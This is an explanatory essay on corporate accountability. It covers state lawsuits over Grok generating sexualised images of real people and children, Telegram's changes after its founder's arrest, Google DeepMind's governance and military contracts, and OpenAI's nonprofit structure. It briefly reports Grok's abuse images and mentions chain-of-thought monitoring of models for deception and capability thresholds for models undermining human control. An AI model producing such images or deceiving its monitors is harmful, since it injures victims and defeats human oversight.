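On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the two companies that used to carry xAI's name. xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk as a defendant, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). No court has yet tested any of the allegations.

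| | Virginia | Oregon | New Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk a defendant | No | No | Yes |
| Main claims about the images | False claims about safeguards, concealed risks | False claims about safeguards, undisclosed defects, unconscionable practice | Deceptive and unconscionable practices, unjust enrichment, public nuisance |
| Highest penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

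All three rely on consumer protection law. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but suits about a company's own statements and products can avoid that protection. Grok's images also come from the company's own software, which makes the protection harder to claim.

Virginia has to prove that what the companies told consumers about their safeguards was false or misleading. The January announcement will probably be central. Virginia alleges that X misled the public by saying it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, since Grok's separate app and website could still do so. But the X statement quoted in Fortune (2026) referred to measures to prevent "the Grok account" from allowing such edits. The companies can argue that this was accurate because that account is the public one on X. Virginia can answer that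 ordinary readers would have taken the statement as a promise about Grok as a whole. X's claims about "zero tolerance" are easier for the companies to defend, because a court may treat them as statements of policy rather than promises of a result.

Oregon makes similar claims and adds two about the product. It alleges that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received Grok, so it must prove that the defects existed and that the companies knew about them at the time. It also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable in itself. If a court accepts that, a company could break the law by releasing an unsafe image tool even if it had never called the tool safe. That would change the industry much more than a ruling about misleading announcements would.

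New Mexico alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of people in the state, including children. Under its Unfair Practices Act, the state must show that the companies knowingly made misleading statements or took advantage of people to a grossly unfair degree. For public nuisance, it must show an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, and it could then seek penalties and money to repair the damage. The complaint also concerns children's data and Grok's legal and medical advice. The state recently won a $375 million verdict against Meta under the same consumer law.

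Consumer law mainly protects people whom a company has misled, such as X users who posted photos because they trusted its assurances. It applies less clearly to a woman in the pictures who has never used X, because she did not rely on any assurance. Individual victims have brought their own suits, including one by three teenagers in Tennessee, who allege that an abuser used school photos to make illegal images.

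The size of any penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If New Mexico proved 50 images and the court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $250,000, which is negligible for SpaceX. If Virginia proved that the companies wilfully misled a million account holders and the court counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The Meta verdict equals 75,000 violations at New Mexico's maximum rate, so courts can reach large numbers. All three states also want orders to change the companies' conduct, which could prevent more harm than the penalties if they set a standard that outsiders can test.

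Naming Musk as a defendant puts more of his own money at risk. He owns about 42% of SpaceX, so he would bear about $42 million of a $100 million penalty on the company, but all of it if the penalty were imposed on him. To hold him liable, New Mexico will have to show that he took part in the unlawful conduct or directed it, not just that he controls the company. The dates and contents of the alleged warnings to him will be the most important evidence.

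### The companies' answer

X replied to Virginia and Oregon in a public statement on 23 November, which Harrison Dupré quotes at length. X called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that such content and explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections after some of them succeeded.

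Circumvention can't account for most of the images, although some users did look for ways around Grok's limits, and Virginia itself alleges that they traded these methods openly. Millions of sexualised images in 11 days is far more than a small group of determined abusers would produce, and the Reuters reporters got them by asking. Counting from the first wave of images, the company took about two weeks to first limit what Grok's account would do. That is faster than a lawsuit usually moves, but slow for a company that could have switched the feature off in an afternoon.

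xAI has also gone to court itself. In July 2026 it sued a user who, it alleges, had turned ordinary photos into sexually explicit images of children in breach of its terms. Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, describes this as one of the first such suits by a technology company. In the same month, xAI was fighting a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photos.

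People who deliberately make such images deserve much of the blame, and suing users could deter some of them. But lawsuits work only if someone can identify the users, and for crimes against children that depends heavily on reports from the company. American companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. The center has said that xAI almost always leaves key information out of its reports, which makes more than 90% of them unusable.

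## Telegram: moderation after its owner's arrest

Telegram is a messaging app with more than a billion monthly users, and its founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, is reportedly its only owner. French police arrested him on 24 August 2024, when his private jet landed near Paris. Prosecutors suspected him of complicity in crimes that other people had organised on the app. He faced up to ten years in prison, whereas Musk can lose only money in New Mexico's civil suit against him. Durov's case is a rare test of what an owner does when inaction puts him personally at risk, and Telegram changed several of its rules within a month of the arrest.

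### One owner and about 50 employees

Durov started Telegram in 2013 with his brother Nikolai. Outside investors have mostly lent the company money by buying its bonds, so no shareholder can vote him out. One investor described Telegram's leadership to Fortune as a "dictatorship". Durov took part in moderation himself. He wrote on his channel, then called Du Rove's Channel, that difficult cases went up to the chief executive.

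In early 2024 Telegram had about 50 full-time employees and 900 million users. It sold advertisements in public channels, premium subscriptions and a growing range of cryptocurrency products, but the Financial Times reported that it lost $173 million in 2023. It also owed about $2 billion. Careful moderation would have required many more employees, and Telegram's light rules attracted some users. Megan Squire of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors online extremist groups, told Fortune (2024) that these groups "love the lack of content moderation".

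Encryption explains little of this. Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only for calls and optional "secret chats", so even the company can't access their contents. It can read ordinary chats and groups, and anyone can read a public channel that advertises drugs.

### Police requests before the arrest

The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, complained of an "almost total lack of response from Telegram to judicial requests" (Stargardter, 2024, *Behind the arrest of Telegram boss, a small Paris cybercrime unit*). Telegram stated in its published policy that it might disclose a terrorism suspect's internet address and phone number if it received a court order, and that it had never done so.

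Child-protection groups had similar complaints. The American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told French investigators that it had sent Telegram 400 reports in 2023 alone. When investigators asked Durov why he had not acted before his arrest, he said there was "never anything solid" in the newspapers, according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. He also said Telegram removed 15 to 20 million accounts a month, and that French investigators had sent requests to the wrong email addresses.

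Telegram did answer some governments. It met 2,461 legal requests from India, its largest market, in the first quarter of 2024. Der Spiegel had earlier reported that Telegram gave user data to German police in terrorism and child abuse cases but ignored some other requests, according to Android Central's *Telegram reportedly gives user data to German authorities*. In March 2022 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a national block on the app, and Telegram complied with the court's demands within two days. Durov apologised and blamed emails sent to the wrong address, much as he later did in France.

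So Telegram had a working process for disclosing data and used it selectively. France had little to threaten the company with. *Décryptage des récentes poursuites à l'encontre du fondateur de la messagerie TELEGRAM* (Dufourq, 2024) puts the fine for ignoring a judicial request at €3,750 for a person and five times that, or €18,750, for a company. Telegram would earn the company fine in about 20 minutes at its 2024 rate of profit, so λ in the harm-sharing model was close to zero.

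### Can an owner answer for his users' crimes?

On 28 August 2024 judges placed Durov under formal investigation for 12 offences. This step means they saw enough evidence to continue, but it does not always lead to a trial. Half of the charges allege complicity in crimes such as drug dealing, fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. The rest include money laundering, refusing to give information to the authorities and supplying encryption without the declarations French law requires.

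Dufourq explains that under ordinary French law, an accomplice must knowingly help with a crime before or while it happens. Doing nothing is not normally enough. Courts have upheld the conviction of a company and its managers for selling accounting software that helped businesses hide their takings, but that software was designed for fraud, while most people use Telegram lawfully. The law makes an exception for people whose job is to prevent the crime. In 1971, France's highest court ruled that a customs officer who let a theft happen on premises he was guarding could be an accomplice. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that an app's owner has a similar duty, or that running the app while knowing about particular crimes amounts to active help.

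French authorities can also use a law of January 2023, which made it a crime to run an online platform that knowingly lets people trade in plainly illegal goods or content, if the platform also breaks certain other rules. An organised gang faces up to ten years in prison. Eight lawyers and academics told Reuters that they knew of no similar law in any other country, according to Arab News' *France uses tough, untested cybercrime law to target Telegram’s Durov* (2024). In the same article, a former American prosecutor said that a US case would need evidence that the operator intended his users to commit crimes.

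Much will depend on what counts as knowledge. In *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code*, Mullenex (2026) expects that courts will have to decide whether repeated requests to remove material are enough to establish it. If so, the 400 reports from the American center could be important evidence, although prosecutors would still have to connect them to Durov and to the crimes in the charges. Otherwise, an owner would be legally safest not reading such requests. Mullenex knew of no successful prosecution under the law as of March 2026.

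The judges released Durov on bail of €5 million, banned him from leaving France and ordered him to report to the police twice a week. In March 2025, they let him return temporarily to Dubai, where Telegram is based. Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025) reported that from July 2025 he could stay in the United Arab Emirates for up to two weeks at a time. AFP reported in November 2025 that the judges had lifted the remaining travel restrictions. His lawyers have asked an appeal court to dismiss the charges and have challenged the case on constitutional grounds. Ведомости's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026) reports that investigators questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, almost two years after the arrest.

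### What Telegram changed

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 5 September 2024 | Removes a statement from its website that it does not process requests about private chats |
| 6 September 2024 | Switches off People Nearby, a feature for finding strangers in the area, and new uploads to its blogging tool |
| 23 September 2024 | Announces that it has removed "problematic content" from search, and that it may give police data on people suspected of any crime that breaks its terms |
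| December 2024 | Joins the Internet Watch Foundation |

Telegram gave up very little by making some of these changes. Durov said fewer than 0.1% of users used People Nearby, and magistrates suspected that drug dealers and pimps were among them. Cleaning up search took more work. After people had abused it to sell illegal goods, Durov said, staff used AI to help find the offending material.

The new disclosure policy goes well beyond terrorism. Tech.co's *Telegram Agrees to Share User Data to Prevent ‘Illicit Activities’* quotes it as covering suspects in criminal cases that involve a breach of Telegram's terms, after the company has done its own legal analysis of the order. Proto Thema (2024) compared the old and new versions and found that Telegram had also dropped its statement that it had never made such a disclosure. That statement seems inconsistent with the thousands of Indian requests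 Telegram had already met. Durov says that the policy used to vary between countries, which may partly explain the inconsistency.

The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity whose analysts found Grok images on a dark web forum, had been asking Telegram to join for years. The charity gives members digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so that software can recognise a copy when someone uploads it. Telegram said its own system already removed hundreds of thousands of such images a month. It agreed to use the charity's lists on the public parts of the app. The lists do not help with new images or anything people share privately.

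### Disclosures to the police

| Requests that Telegram met | January to September 2024 | October to December 2024 | Change in monthly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 220 | 673 | 9 times |
| United States | 14 | 886 | 190 times |
| India | 6,992 | 7,649 | 3.3 times |

The French figures, from Arab News' *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities* (2025), show a sharper rise when broken down by quarter. Telegram met four requests in the first quarter of 2024, six in the second and 210 in the third, which included the arrest. The American figures are from 404 Media, and the Indian ones from Durov and Gizmodo's *After Founder’s Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users*. The increase continued into the first quarter of 2025, when Telegram disclosed data on 22,777 users worldwide, compared with 5,826 a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Telegram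 Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*.

Durov denies that the arrest changed Telegram's policy. In an October 2024 Telegram post, he wrote that "little has changed" and that European police had simply begun to use the contact point required by the EU's Digital Services Act. In 2025, he added that it was the French police who had finally started to comply with European rules.

His explanation may account for part of the French increase, but not the American one, because European rules don't govern where the FBI sends its requests. It also doesn't fit Britain, which is outside the EU and where more than 98% of the requests Telegram met in 2024 came in the last quarter. Police elsewhere may have sent more requests after reading that Telegram would now answer them. Telegram publishes the number of requests it meets but not the number it receives, so outsiders can't calculate how often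 it refuses.

Some evidence also comes from outside the company. People working on organised crime cases told AFP that French judicial authorities had noticed better cooperation since the arrest. In March 2024, Australia's online safety regulator asked Telegram about terrorist and child abuse material, with answers due in May. Telegram replied in October, and the regulator later fined it nearly A$1 million for the delay. Telegram called the fine unfair, saying it had answered every question.

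### Did illegal material fall?

More disclosures help the police catch suspects, but they don't show that crime on the app has fallen. Telegram says it removed 15.4 million groups and channels in 2024. That number would rise if moderation improved, but also if offenders opened more channels to replace the ones they had lost.

The clearest outside evidence comes from Chinese-language markets where criminals bought stolen data and laundered scam proceeds. In May 2025, after research by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Elliptic, Telegram closed thousands of accounts linked to two of the largest markets. One of them, Haowang Guarantee, had handled about $27 billion in payments. In June, WIRED reported that similar markets on Telegram had already taken over much of the trade. Telegram declined to ban them all, arguing that some Chinese users needed them to get around their government's limits on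 moving money abroad.

Telegram therefore seems to have changed how it deals with the police much more than what people can buy on the app. The French charges may have encouraged this, since refusing requests is an offence that prosecutors can easily document.

### Bonds, profits and app stores

Telegram also had financial reasons to moderate more strictly. Durov told the Financial Times in March 2024 that he was considering a stock market listing, and holders of some Telegram bonds could convert them into shares at a discount if the company listed. Advertisers and large funds prefer a company that isn't known for drug markets. Durov said Telegram made a profit of $547 million in 2024, and the company raised another $1.7 billion from bonds in 2025.

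However, these plans were several years old, and French disclosures stayed below ten a quarter until the summer of the arrest. The two causes are hard to separate because the arrest probably strengthened the financial motive. Lenders had to consider what would happen to a company run by one man if he went to prison.

App stores had been pressing Telegram for longer than France had. Apple briefly removed the app in 2018 because of child abuse material, and Durov said in April 2024 that Apple and Google put more pressure on him than governments did. This pressure may explain why Telegram already removed some material before 2024. But it is a poor explanation for the jump in disclosures, because app stores look at what users can see in an app and care much less whether Telegram answers French police.

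Durov's testimony supports the simpler explanation. He told magistrates that he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations" while in custody. Because he owns the whole company, any fine on Telegram already reduced his own wealth, but the company could not shield him from four days in custody.

### Private communication and political pressure

Durov argues that governments should act against the service rather than its chief executive. After his release, he wrote that "no innovator will ever build new tools" if they risk personal liability for other people's abuse (Fortune, 2024). The requirement of knowledge should protect most inventors, but until a court defines it, a cautious owner may delete lawful channels, and the people who lose them will find it hard to object. The 2023 law's drafters saw some of this danger and, according to a note published by the Assemblée nationale,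 worded the offence so that it would not cover every platform with illegal offers on it.

The encryption charges are more worrying than the ones about drugs and child abuse, because they would apply equally to an app with no criminals on it. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called them "a very serious escalation" in Axios' *France's encryption tech law used to charge Telegram founder rankles privacy advocates* (2024). A French defence lawyer told Reuters that Signal, an app that encrypts every message end to end, should also check whether it complies with the law. Telegram says that it has never disclosed the contents of a private message and would leave a country rather than weaken its encryption. But it now hands over internet addresses and phone numbers more often, and these can still identify a dissident. Telegram gave India data on 23,535 users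 in 2024, and the totals do not show what those people were suspected of.

Durov also accuses France of using the case for political ends. In May 2025 he wrote that a western European government, which he hinted was France by using a baguette emoji, had asked him to silence conservative voices in Romania before a presidential election, and that he had refused. That September he alleged that French intelligence had offered, through an intermediary, to speak well of him to his judge if Telegram removed some Moldovan channels. French officials have rejected both accusations, and Durov has published no proof. But a prosecution that lasts for years gives a government the opportunity to make such an offer, whether or not France made one.

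Russia has gone further, issuing an international wanted notice for Durov in July 2026, according to Euronews' *La Russie émet un avis de recherche international* (2026). ИноСМИ's *Дурова загнали в ловушку* (2026), relaying Le Figaro, reports that he is accused of complicity in terrorism through Telegram. On paper, this resembles the French theory. Russia had little need of France's example, since it had already tried to block Telegram from 2018 to 2020 after Durov refused to give its security service the means to decrypt messages. The two cases differ mainly in the courts. French judges can dismiss a weak case, and Durov's lawyers have asked them to, but a defendant in Russia has little chance of a dismissal when the security service wants to win.

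### Managers' liability in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes managers liable for disobeying the regulator, Ofcom, rather than for their users' crimes. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering its questions. That manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from ignoring the questions or lying. Ofcom can also order a company to take specific steps to protect children. A company that disobeys such an order without a reasonable excuse can be guilty of a crime, and so can directors or managers who agreed to the disobedience or let it happen through neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

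A manager in Britain therefore learns exactly what he must do before he risks prison, which addresses much of Durov's complaint. This delays enforcement, because Ofcom must first investigate and then give the company a chance to comply. Both countries also have trouble reaching an owner who lives abroad, and France could arrest Durov only because he flew to Paris.

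## Google DeepMind: an AI lab's attempts at independence from its parent company

Courts and regulators usually act after a company has done harm, but the founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, tried to set limits in advance when they sold it to Google in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the lab in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They needed far more money and computing power than they had, and Google could supply both. But Google's two founders held most of its shareholder votes, so DeepMind's founders could rely only on Google's promises.

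### Google's promises in 2014

Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. As conditions of the sale, Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse.

The public learned of the board only through a leak. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly in the following years, but DeepMind would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever stopped anything. The 1843 article also described an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. This agreement addressed the founders' greatest fear but did little about the ordinary products that Google could sell in the meantime.

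### The talks on a separate legal structure

The founders soon wanted more than a board, and Hassabis and Suleyman got Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports these details from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*.

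DeepMind's founders considered several legal forms. DeepMind could have become a separate company within Alphabet when Google reorganised itself under that new parent company in 2015. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a later plan for a "global interest company" with a public mission. The founders also suggested a nonprofit structure, according to The Verge Today, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. A separate company within Alphabet would still have answered to Alphabet. Only a board with independent members would have given DeepMind mission guardians, meaning directors its investor had not appointed.

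Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. DeepMind's dependence on Google's money was probably one reason the founders could not insist on independence. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of the lab's debt that year. Hoffman's billion dollars would have covered less than two years of losses at that rate. DeepMind said at the time that it had explored several structures and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

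Fudzilla (2021) reports that Hassabis told staff an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work instead. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was due to join. Most of the people judging whether a project was too risky therefore worked for the company that hoped to profit from it.

Hassabis came to think that he had been asking for the wrong thing. He told Mallaby that even an oversight board would probably make the wrong choice in a crisis, and that a safety charter written years ahead would set the wrong limits. He preferred to earn Google's trust and have a say when safety questions came up. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, replies that a person with a say faces the same pressure as a board, and also has company shares and friendships to protect. Hassabis reached this view after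 Google had refused the alternative, so it is hard to know how far the argument persuaded him and how far he was making the best of a defeat.

This kind of influence lasts only as long as the person keeps the job. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs it day to day, does not have the title of chief executive and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and autonomy in research.

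### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) recounts, and published AI principles that covered the whole company. The principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Later that year Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

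It still allowed other military business. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion cloud computing agreement with the Israeli government. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to drop its military contracts. TIME, which obtained their letter, reported that Google's cloud division was selling AI developed at DeepMind to several governments and militaries.

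*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that Google removed the whole list of banned applications on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in line with international law and human rights, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

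An outsider could have checked a contract against the old list, but under the new principles Google itself weighs benefits against harms case by case. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the benefits had always needed to substantially outweigh the risks. That is hard to accept, since he co-wrote the post that announced the list's deletion. His geopolitical argument is stronger, since many people who opposed Maven in 2018 may think differently about defence work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But it supports only some military work, which Google could have allowed by narrowing the list instead of deleting it.

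| Date | Google's military work since the change |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Signs a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon |
| December 2025 | Supplies Gemini, its main family of AI models, for the launch of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal |
| February 2026 | Withdraws from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms |
| April 2026 | Agrees to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks |

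For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained records of the July 2025 contract and similar ones with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The records describe prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Gemini was still on GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal in August 2026.

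The April agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports that Turner quotes, it states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has little power to enforce these limits, because the agreement gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

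Google's internal review can still stop a project. Bloomberg found records showing that Google withdrew from the drone contest after an ethics review, although the company officially cited a lack of resources. Reviewers can recognise a drone swarm as a weapon before anyone builds it, but a general licence for classified use gives them no particular project to examine, and Google may never learn what the military did with the AI model. In the harm-sharing model, λ is close to zero for harm that nobody can trace to the product.

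### Why the second staff protest failed

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the classified deal. About 250 had earlier petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any agreement without firm limits. Turner, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, drafted 25 pages of contract terms and review procedures and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to policy staff. Turner says the policy staff never evaluated the proposal before Google signed. This account gives only his side, and he cannot publish the private conversations behind it.

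London staff began a union drive in May. They want Google to restore the 2018 commitment and keep its AI from the American and Israeli militaries, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership*. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Turner resigned in June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left that month over the contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. She says in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that such technology makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war. Google kept the contract and has told staff that giving the military access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support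 national security.

A similar protest had worked in 2018, when giving up Maven cost Google little. Direct revenue doesn't explain the different outcome very well, since the July 2025 contract's maximum value equals about four hours of Alphabet's revenue. By 2026, however, Google could lose far more than a contract by refusing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused similar terms, and Google was fighting the same government in antitrust cases. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, had already speculated that Google changed its principles in 2025 because it feared ill-treatment by the administration. He also said he knew that Sergey Brin disliked military uses of AI. Whether or not Brin still did, he and Larry Page had the votes to stop the contract and didn't use them.

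### Who reviews a new model

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, deals with severe harm from the company's most advanced models. The framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches one such level when it is skilled enough to give serious help to someone planning a major cyberattack. Other levels concern weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control.

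Google tests a model against lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before it reaches a critical level. If the model crosses an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan. If it reaches a critical level, they must also write a safety case arguing that the protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Since September 2025 the framework has also covered some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

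The framework's February 2025 version names only internal governance bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (led by Legg), DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Their members know the technology well, but nobody outside the company can overrule them if they approve a risky release. Google also warns in this version that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones. It thus reserved the right to respond to competition as the race model predicts.

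Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version and opened it to all users of the Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card, the standard summary of a model's tests and limits, until three weeks later. The card was short, and a full technical report followed in June. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for significant new models, and had signed international commitments on transparency in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

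Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse when anyone could use it. The delay also mattered because the public had Gemini 2.5 Pro well before Google's documentation reported that it had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in testing. The model had not reached the critical level, and Google said it was speeding up work on protections.

Google did better with later models. In August 2025 it treated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, as having crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added safeguards before release. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch that November, with a separate report on its tests under the framework. These steps suggest that the framework affects what Google does, though none of these models made Google choose between profit and holding back a model that had reached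 a critical capability level.

Classified use could be a harder test. Turner argues that any credible safety case would rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of deception. He expects the military to run Gemini on isolated servers, where Google's staff could not monitor its reasoning. His account of the servers is an informed guess, and the military could train its own monitors.

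### Does a rich parent make a lab safer?

A lab with a large, profitable parent should find it easier to be cautious. According to Axios, OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, while Alphabet can pay for DeepMind from its advertising profits. Google also has a famous brand to protect, and it doesn't need each new model to impress investors before the next funding round.

Google's conduct before ChatGPT fits this argument. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public. When staff asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity, Dean answered that a mistake would damage its reputation more than a startup's, so it had to move more conservatively. Hassabis was giving the whole industry similar advice around then. In TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, he said he would advocate not moving fast and breaking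 things.

Google sped up within months. It declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar" and urged Google not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled her team's assessment that it was not ready. She said she had passed the concerns to senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch. In April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

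Google was still rich and had the same brand, but waiting had become more expensive. Suppose a chatbot would earn Google 40 but take 30 from its search business, and that the expected cost of errors and scandals is 20. If no rival has a chatbot, launching one gains Google only 10, which is less than the expected cost, so Google waits. Once a rival's chatbot has taken the 30 anyway, launching gains the full 40, so Google launches even though its product is no safer. Google's caution before ChatGPT may therefore have owed as much to protecting its search business as to concern about harm.

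The pressure continued after Google caught up. In a February 2025 memo, Brin urged AI staff to work about 60 hours a week and complained of "nanny products" overrun with filters. The Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind below OpenAI and Anthropic in its two 2025 safety indexes. The grades depend on which measures the institute chose, and companies can score higher by disclosing more, but there is no sign in them that having a rich parent company had put the lab ahead on safety.

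Alphabet's wealth lets DeepMind survive late releases. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and the head of one benchmarking company told Nolan that Google could still do very well without the best model. But engineers blamed the delays on weak coding abilities rather than on safety work, and Google reorganised in response. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Pichai told staff "we have to accelerate" and Kavukcuoglu called for "absolute intention and velocity".

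Hassabis now wants rules from outside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his 2026 proposal for a standards body within the US government to oversee labs that build frontier models. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its rules would also apply to Google's rivals, so a lab that took more care would have less reason to fear falling behind.

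## OpenAI: a nonprofit board's power over a commercial lab

OpenAI started with the independent directors that DeepMind's founders had requested from Google and never got, and it took on investors later. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015 to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its directors could lawfully turn down any amount of profit for the sake of that mission, which gave them far more formal power than anyone at DeepMind had to restrain Google. In November 2023 they used that power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they reinstated him within five days.

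### The original design

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their fiduciary duty to its purpose. OpenAI's directors also chose their own successors, so no donor could vote them out. Its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", who cannot practically sue as a group, so the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

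By 2017 the founders also wanted a for-profit company, because donations would not pay for the staff and computing power they needed. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk, who had given $38 million, wanted to control this company but the other founders objected. Musk left the board in 2018 and later sued, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. According to PBS, he testified that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but that his share would have shrunk as OpenAI grew. Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI.

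OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019. The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the company, so the nonprofit's directors had final authority over everything the company did. Investors and staff received a claim on profits but no vote on who sat on the board. OpenAI capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also warned investors in writing that the mission came before profit and that they should think of their investment as something like a donation.

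If an early investor's $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Because the cap was so high, investors kept all the gains from any ordinary success and had the usual reasons to want fast growth. The cap determined who would benefit if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich, while protection against unsafe products depended on the board.

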